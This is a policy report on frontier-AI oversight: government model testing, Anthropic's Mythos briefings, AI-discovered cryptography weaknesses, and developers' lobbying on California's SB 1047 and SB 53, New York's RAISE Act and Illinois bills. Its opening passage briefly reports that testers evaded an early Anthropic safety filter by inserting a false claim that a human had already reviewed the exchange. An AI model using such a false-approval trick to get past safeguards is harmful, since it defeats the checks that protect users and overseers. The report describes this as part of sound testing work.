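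The institutes tell the company what problems they find so that it can fix them before others exploit them. Their testers got past one of Anthropic's early filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer during a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

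Neither institute has a legal duty to publish its findings. The two institutes published their joint results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic and OpenAI described the flaws in their own products. The public has seen reports on only some of CAISI's evaluations. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

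The government's side has also been changing. The June executive order on voluntary testing put the NSA, the code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, in charge of evaluating models' hacking abilities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, so testing has begun to resemble clearance. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If testers answer to political staff, companies and the public have less reason to trust that the results are purely technical.

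### The Claude Mythos Preview briefings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners. Anthropic also published a system card, although most readers couldn't use the model.

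Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials on the offensive and defensive abilities of its Mythos model before the launch. They included officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect government networks and essential services. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and that the NSA got access to the model.

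Being told about a model is much less useful to a government than having access to it. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CISA still couldn't use it, though other agencies could, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House was negotiating over wider federal use even as the government tried to blacklist Anthropic. By July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

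Information also did not always pass between government offices. Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders complained privately that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not adequately briefed them on using the model to find flaws. State officials depended on what Anthropic had made public. On April 28, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center circulated a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), that relayed the company's account and gave a release date for the preview that was a week too late.

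In May, Anthropic briefed more people directly. It held sessions for federal agencies' chief information officers on May 7 and 8, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In mid-May, its executives briefed the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors. They also demonstrated the model, according to *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of "Mythos" AI Model* (2026), a bulletin from ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team.

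Legislators learn more about a model from a demonstration than from general testimony, but the company picks the examples. After the launch, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Spotting a bug is easier once someone has announced it, so this doesn't prove that the smaller models could have replaced Mythos. In June, an outside review by Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. An official who had seen only the successes could easily have missed that distinction.

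Mythos quickly affected policy. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits it with making the administration reconsider its retreat from safety testing.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and they published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. In an op-ed quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases, she cited the thousands of vulnerabilities the model had found as a reason to act.

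In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said Mythos had shown "in an instant" that AI carries enormous risk. Her first priority was "visibility into these models" through required disclosures and independent audits. The draft would also raise CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year to make it a credible counterpart to the companies. Trahan had taken the same approach in earlier bills on social media, so Mythos probably changed her sense of urgency more than her ideas. She cited Anthropic's public announcement that the model was too dangerous to release, so the company's private briefings may have mattered less to her.

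### The cryptography weaknesses

Anthropic has published some of its models' discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

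Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more serious set of findings differently. Starting in the summer, they and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. The first official disclosure came on December 2, when the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

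Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses didn't affect the American post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans, according to The Record.

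The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates. Secrecy about methods makes sense, because a description could help an attacker while the vulnerable systems are still in use. Secrecy about dates is harder to assess, because it may hide clues about how quickly others could repeat the work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies reported promptly.

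Partial disclosure had drawbacks too. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and bitcoin plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. The title quotes a US official who was trying to calm people down.

The NSA had meanwhile asked the companies to stop AI-powered cryptography research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused their work in response, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei, however, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

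The joint statement defends the research as a way to give defenders time and, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It doesn't mention a pause. Altman sounded more accommodating on a podcast the next day, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" and saying the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

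The NSA is considering rules that would go further, Geo News reported. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and insist on seeing significant code-breaking results first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Having to show the NSA results first would give companies less say over what officials see, but the public might learn even less.

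Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies could still do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

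## What did the developers do about California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take care to prevent catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic declined to support the July version, asked for fifteen changes and got about half of what it wanted. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not ask him to sign.

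### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. A start-up that couldn't spend $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning, would have had no duties as a developer.

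The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something criminal with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

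Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol was much like the safety frameworks that several developers already had. In it, the developer had to explain how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to test the model and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

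The standard throughout was reasonable care, a negligence-law term for the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer could therefore suffer a disaster without having broken the law. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

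The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would not have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. But the duty of care extended to copies that others had modified.

The other provisions were about checking and enforcement:

- From 2026, an independent auditor would review each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance.
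- Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.
- Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and the company could not silence or punish them for it.
- The attorney general could sue. Fines ran up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million model, that is $10 million and $30 million.

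Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements in an earlier version of SB 1047 "not onerous," partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The staff also pointed out that the bill did not set up a licensing system or ban models above a certain size.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

The version of the bill that Anthropic read in July was tougher. It would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and collect the companies' protocols. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and write protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. From 2026, the state could have fined a company for a violation even if it hurt nobody.

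Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter on July 23. It agreed that the risks were real and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. It mainly proposed replacing most enforcement before harm with liability afterwards. Each developer would design and publish its own protocol, and the state would act if the developer lied about it or failed to carry it out. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

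Anthropic gave two arguments for this. The first was that nobody yet knew the best practices, so a state agency could easily prescribe the wrong ones. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months writing its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The second was that developers should answer for other people's misuse because they can in principle train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its laptop.

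The letter asked for six main changes:

1. Limit enforcement before harm to cases where a developer has no published protocol or doesn't implement it, makes materially false statements about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk. The reason was that the field needed room to experiment.
2. Make the quality of the protocol a factor in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. This would give companies a reason to write good ones.
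3. Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let an existing agency raise the threshold for covered models. Anthropic thought the division's mandate was vague and noted that it had no experience of building frontier models.
4. Delete a rule that developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices, because it had nothing to do with catastrophes and might distort the market.
5. Delete the duty of cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model, because it duplicated federal requirements.
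6. Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about the protocol or failures to comply with it. Anthropic feared that broader protection would encourage spurious complaints and leak intellectual property.

It called nine others minor:

7. Expect less precision and reproducibility from tests, because methods were changing fast and a company can't describe every test before a training run that lasts months.
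8. Fix wording that might have barred outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it.
9. Remove perjury and other criminal penalties, which the bill didn't need.
10. Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm, since they are a federal matter, and delete the vague catch-all.
11. Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years instead of filing it with the division.
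12. Drop the whistleblower duties of contractors, a group that Anthropic said could run from data labelers to food vendors.
13. Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the work cost $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. This would be more predictable and would spare smaller companies.
14. Replace court-ordered deletion of a model with "full securing," in which the company keeps a few heavily protected copies. Deletion could destroy a very expensive asset for good.
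15. Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, so that staff could deal with the incident first.

### What it got

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described the changes one by one. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final bill.

| Request | Result | What the final bill did |
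|---|---|---|
| 1. Less enforcement before harm | Partly adopted | Tied most fines on developers to harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation |
| 2. Protocol quality as a factor in reasonable care | Adopted | Made it one of four factors |
| 3. No Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted | Abolished the division, but gave an existing agency power to set thresholds, issue guidance and write binding rules for auditors |
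| 4. No uniform pricing | Adopted | Deleted the rule |
| 5. No customer checks by cloud companies | Refused | Kept them |
| 6. Narrower whistleblower protection | Refused | Still protected reports about any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law |
| 7. Less exacting tests | Partly adopted | Required records of specific tests before release instead of before training, but in enough detail for others to repeat them |
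| 8. No obstacle to outside testing | Adopted | Exempted use of a model purely for training or reasonable evaluation |
| 9. No perjury | Adopted | Replaced the certification with an ordinary statement of compliance |
| 10. Narrower definition of critical harm | Partly adopted | Kept the catch-all and added no military exclusion, but exempted work where the duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract |
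| 11. Published protocols | Adopted | Required a redacted public copy, and retention for five years after the model was withdrawn |
| 12. No whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly adopted | Let contractors rely on the developer's reporting process, but still barred them from silencing or punishing staff |
| 13. Higher fine-tuning threshold | Partly adopted | Set a $10 million minimum without the 10 percent alternative |
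| 14. Securing instead of deletion | Partly adopted | Stopped naming deletion and shutdown as remedies, but did not adopt the substitute |
| 15. Fifteen days to report incidents | Refused | Kept 72 hours |

That makes five requests adopted, seven partly adopted and three refused. SB 53 later gave developers the 15 days.

The legislature seems to have restricted fines more than Anthropic asked. The company would have let the state act against a developer that lied about its protocol, even if no one was in danger. Under the final bill, the attorney general could have fined a developer for such a lie only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, and would otherwise have had to seek an injunction or use another law.

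Other parts of the bill became stricter after July. The first audits moved up from 2028 to 2026. The final text also dropped the July condition that courts could issue orders only when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would have remained hard to get.

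### Why Anthropic did not endorse the bill

In July, Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators adopted every amendment. If they adopted only some, it "may or may not" support the bill. On August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic (2024) believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added, "However, we are not certain of this."

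Amodei saw three main benefits. First, companies would have to write protocols and be honest about them. Some still had none, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. Second, tying liability to the quality of a protocol would encourage companies to write effective ones. Third, developers would have to put more effort into the science of reducing risk. He thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. He also said that companies like his own could feasibly bear the cost of compliance.

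His doubts were mostly about how the state would use its powers. The agency that took over from the Frontier Model Division would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty of care. Officials might therefore use audits to bring back the detailed control that Anthropic had objected to in July. The attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred could also lead to "overreach." The three refused requests still bothered him, though he thought the burdens would be manageable if officials were judicious.

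Amodei also worried that, in the longer term, people might associate all regulation of catastrophic AI risk with bad rules if the first such law turned out to be burdensome or illogical. He partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition to it, saying they had underestimated this problem until very late.

So Amodei leaned in favor of signing the bill but left the decision to Newsom. Anthropic may have had other reasons for not endorsing it outright, such as not wanting to quarrel with investors or other technology companies, but neither letter contains evidence of that. Its position was easy to misread, and the day after Amodei wrote, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) still listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents.

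### OpenAI's letter and the replies

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day as Amodei wrote to Newsom. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill outright and proposed no amendments. OpenAI (2024) argued that:

- Weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, and federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. If states competed for the few available specialists, they would weaken the federal effort.
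- A single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China, while a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation.
- The bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or simply not release their models in the state.

Kwon accepted that states could legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He also listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. Nothing he described in them would require frontier developers to do anything. By his account, the bills would give the federal AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen researchers' access to computing, and improve AI education.

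Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," as Silicon Republic quoted him. He was nearly right. Kwon did mention the protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but his only objection was to California being in charge. Wiener overstated OpenAI's position when he said it had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable." In his letter, Kwon supported only "the intent behind some of" the bill's provisions.

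Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would have no such protection.

Two days later, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They accused it of making departing staff give up the right to criticize it or lose millions of dollars in equity, and of releasing GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Both accusations bear on the bill because OpenAI was asking legislators to rely on voluntary commitments and federal action, and the federal proposals it cited did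 not protect whistleblowers.

They also answered the claim that talent would leave, by arguing that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office. They added that OpenAI had given similar warnings about the EU AI Act and had not left Europe. This is a good reply to the threat of relocation, but it doesn't rule out the other possibility Lofgren raised, that some companies would keep models out of California. Few developers, though, would want to give up so large a market.

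Saunders and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's objections did not "seem in good faith," since Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. Bad faith is harder to prove, because the licensing Altman asked for in 2023 would have been federal, and a company can sincerely want federal rules and reject state ones. But federal rules were also unlikely to constrain OpenAI soon, because Congress was not close to passing any in 2024. Seven months after its objections, OpenAI asked the White House for a shield from state laws, which makes bad faith more plausible.

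The two men contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns and then changed its view after legislators addressed some of them. They said they disagreed with some of Anthropic's changes to the bill but did not say which.

### The other companies, the investors and Congress

Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe," endanger open-source models that start-ups rely on, and depend on "standards that do not exist," according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The August amendments, which came after his letter, helped open-source developers somewhat, for example by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. They also clarified that the original developer would be responsible for a modified model only if its own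 work had materially enabled the harm. Sherman's point about standards was close to Anthropic's, though Anthropic concluded that companies should write their own protocols and be liable for bad ones.

Google also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, was the exception among the heads of the large developers. In a post on X on August 26, he said it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, which was likely to cover xAI.

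Investors campaigned hard against SB 1047. In June, the start-up investor Y Combinator sent a letter, signed by more than 100 start-ups, arguing that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who misuse a model, not its developer. The letter also claimed that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this false, because perjury requires knowingly lying under oath. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also criticized the bill. Few start-ups would have met the $100 million threshold, so their more serious worry was that large developers might stop publishing the free models that start-ups build on.

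Business groups made the same case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and argued that they would duplicate federal work and discourage small businesses from using open-source AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill.

Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed." Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, also raised concerns. Before OpenAI wrote, members of California's congressional delegation had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged, and Kwon cited them to support his position.

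The bill also had well-known supporters. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. Hinton, who once worked at Google, said the subject needed "legislation with real teeth."

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

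Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for his veto. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. Second, it would have applied strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted a law based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems could do.

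The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because by Epoch AI's estimates few models had passed the compute threshold even by May 2026. The second fits the bill's purpose less well, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot, and a rule based on high-risk settings might never apply to that chatbot.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto mostly differed from the companies' objections. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. None of the company letters shared his complaint that the bill left out small models, and Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold. Newsom did share the industry's concern for innovation, and he opened his veto message by noting that California was home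 to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the message is a public justification, so it doesn't show how much he weighed the lobbying, or Pelosi's opposition, in private.

Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, while the state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Newsom. Newsom then convened experts to work out a different approach, which led to SB 53 the following year.

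### Did Anthropic improve the bill or weaken it?

Anthropic clearly had some influence. It asked for changes in July, the legislature made many of them in August, and several closely match its letter. Silicon Republic credited the company with the idea of limiting lawsuits before a catastrophe. But others wanted some of the same changes. Y Combinator had attacked the perjury clause in June. Calvin wrote that both start-ups and larger companies had objected to uniform pricing, and that unnamed stakeholders had complained about the overhead of a new agency. Wiener had also promised the Assembly's privacy committee in June that he would keep working on enforcement and whistleblower protection. The letters don't show how much Anthropic contributed to the changes.

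The case that Anthropic improved the bill is strongest on transparency. The July version required companies to send their protocols to a state office, while the final version required them to publish redacted copies, which would have helped outside researchers and journalists as well as officials. Legislators also removed the pricing rule, which had little to do with safety, and a possible obstacle to outside testing. They made a protocol's quality relevant in court, which would have given companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

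Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took the opposite view in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. It wrote that bills including SB 1047 had come out of committee with "a little less teeth," and noted that the amendments to SB 1047 followed Anthropic's suggestions. It was right about enforcement, since the state lost an agency dedicated to frontier models and most of its power to fine a careless developer before anyone was in danger. Liability is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is mass death, because the victims can't be made whole and the company might not have enough money to pay for the damage. The audits and injunctions kept some pressure on developers before a disaster, but Anthropic had doubts about both.

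On balance, the amendments made the bill clearer and more transparent but less able to stop a reckless company in time. Wiener may have thought them necessary to get the bill through the Assembly, but they did not calm the opposition. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and nine senators voted against the milder one.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge than the effects of its requests. Many of the requests would have saved it money or trouble, for example by reducing whistleblower complaints, allowing more time to report incidents and preventing forced deletion of its models. It already had a safety framework, so a duty to write one would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one. But it also asked legislators to make developers share liability for catastrophes that other people cause, which a company that cared only about its costs would hardly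 have done. The letters are consistent with Anthropic wanting a safety law that would cost it little.

OpenAI's letter is even less revealing, because the company never discussed in it what would make a state law acceptable. Wiener could not have gained the company's support by amending the bill.

Anthropic could have asked Newsom to sign the bill once it had decided the bill was probably good. It's unclear whether that would have mattered, because Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost, and Anthropic had never asked Wiener to change that.

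## Which state laws have developers backed or opposed since SB 1047?

Since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a stricter measure, which the House has not yet accepted. Anthropic supported all of these in their final form and wants each state to go further than the last. OpenAI first warned California against new rules, then backed laws similar to California's, and now opposes the Massachusetts measure.

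### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor."

SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and relied on disclosure and incident reports instead. The state can punish a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, but not one that writes a weak framework and keeps to it. Other states were also turning from liability to transparency, partly because SB 1047 was controversial. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this shift in bills in New York and Michigan.

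Legislators then narrowed SB 53 itself to satisfy its opponents. By September 5 they had:

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- taken away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers;
- let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, as long as they sent the state confidential summaries;
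- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Because of the last change, developers have to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. The new maximum penalty is also far below SB 1047's fines for the largest models, which would have risen with training costs.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the date of the narrowed text. Anthropic (2025) still preferred a federal law but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. Its main argument was that pressure from rivals might lead a company to cut back on its voluntary safety framework, and that a legal duty would stop any developer from gaining an advantage that way.

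Anthropic also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just taken that power away from the attorney general. Anthropic did not ask them to restore the audits, although it supported compulsory audits in Illinois the next year.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom urging him not to adopt rules that might drive AI start-ups out of California. The letter did not name the bill, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. If he meant SB 53, his concern about start-ups was odd, because few of them train models above the bill's compute threshold and even fewer have $500 million in revenue.

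The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it, though the committee warned that some groups might not have considered the latest changes. Two executives of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI bills could violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause by restricting trade between states.

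OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. It also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a Politico article (Bordelon 2026), connects Calvin's subpoena to his work on the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said instead on X in October 2025 that OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and that Encode had filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding. That would justify questions about Encode's links to Musk, but Calvin said the subpoena also demanded his private communications about SB 53, which are hard to connect with Musk's case.

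### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Industry groups quickly asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress said it would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, argued that the bill would effectively block the release of open frontier models in the state. This was the more serious objection, as it had been to SB 1047. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran advertisements against the bill. Meta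 and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

Anthropic also had doubts. Its co-founder Jack Clark called some of the key definitions overly broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies." Transformer cited the $100 million threshold in response to similar complaints from the Chamber of Progress, and the threshold also weakens Clark's point about smaller companies.

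New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to decide on a bill, and can agree to sign it only if legislators promise to amend it later. Technology lobbyists took advantage of both customs, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI urged Governor Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53, Terms.Law (2026) reports. She proposed replacing its text almost word for word with that of SB 53. One source quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto," because the large developers already had to obey the same rules in California. Her proposal went beyond what the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had been asking for.

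Legislators won back some of what they had lost, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must do so once they reasonably believe that one has occurred. They must explain in detail how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to explain only how they "approach" them. The large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and the department can write further rules.

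The final act dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the spending test. It now covers large developers by revenue, as California's does, so a company that has raised billions but sells little can escape most of the duties. The sponsors said the spending test would also have covered more Chinese developers. An earlier amendment had removed independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk found that the act prohibits false statements about a model's catastrophic risks but penalizes them only if they concern the company's compliance with its framework.

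Hochul signed New York's AI safety and transparency bill in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Lehane called the combination of the New York and California laws "a big step in the right direction," according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Two bills in Illinois

In spring 2026, OpenAI supported two quite different Illinois bills. One, SB 3444, would have limited lawsuits against developers over "critical harms," which included 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. To qualify for protection, a company would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic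 AI harm* (2026).

SB 3444's liability shield would have mattered most for companies that were careless but not reckless. It would have protected such a company after a disaster if the company had published its reports, whereas SB 1047 could have made it liable. Anthropic, which had argued for shared liability in California in 2024, opposed SB 3444.

OpenAI endorsed the other bill, SB 315, in May. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Anthropic also supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

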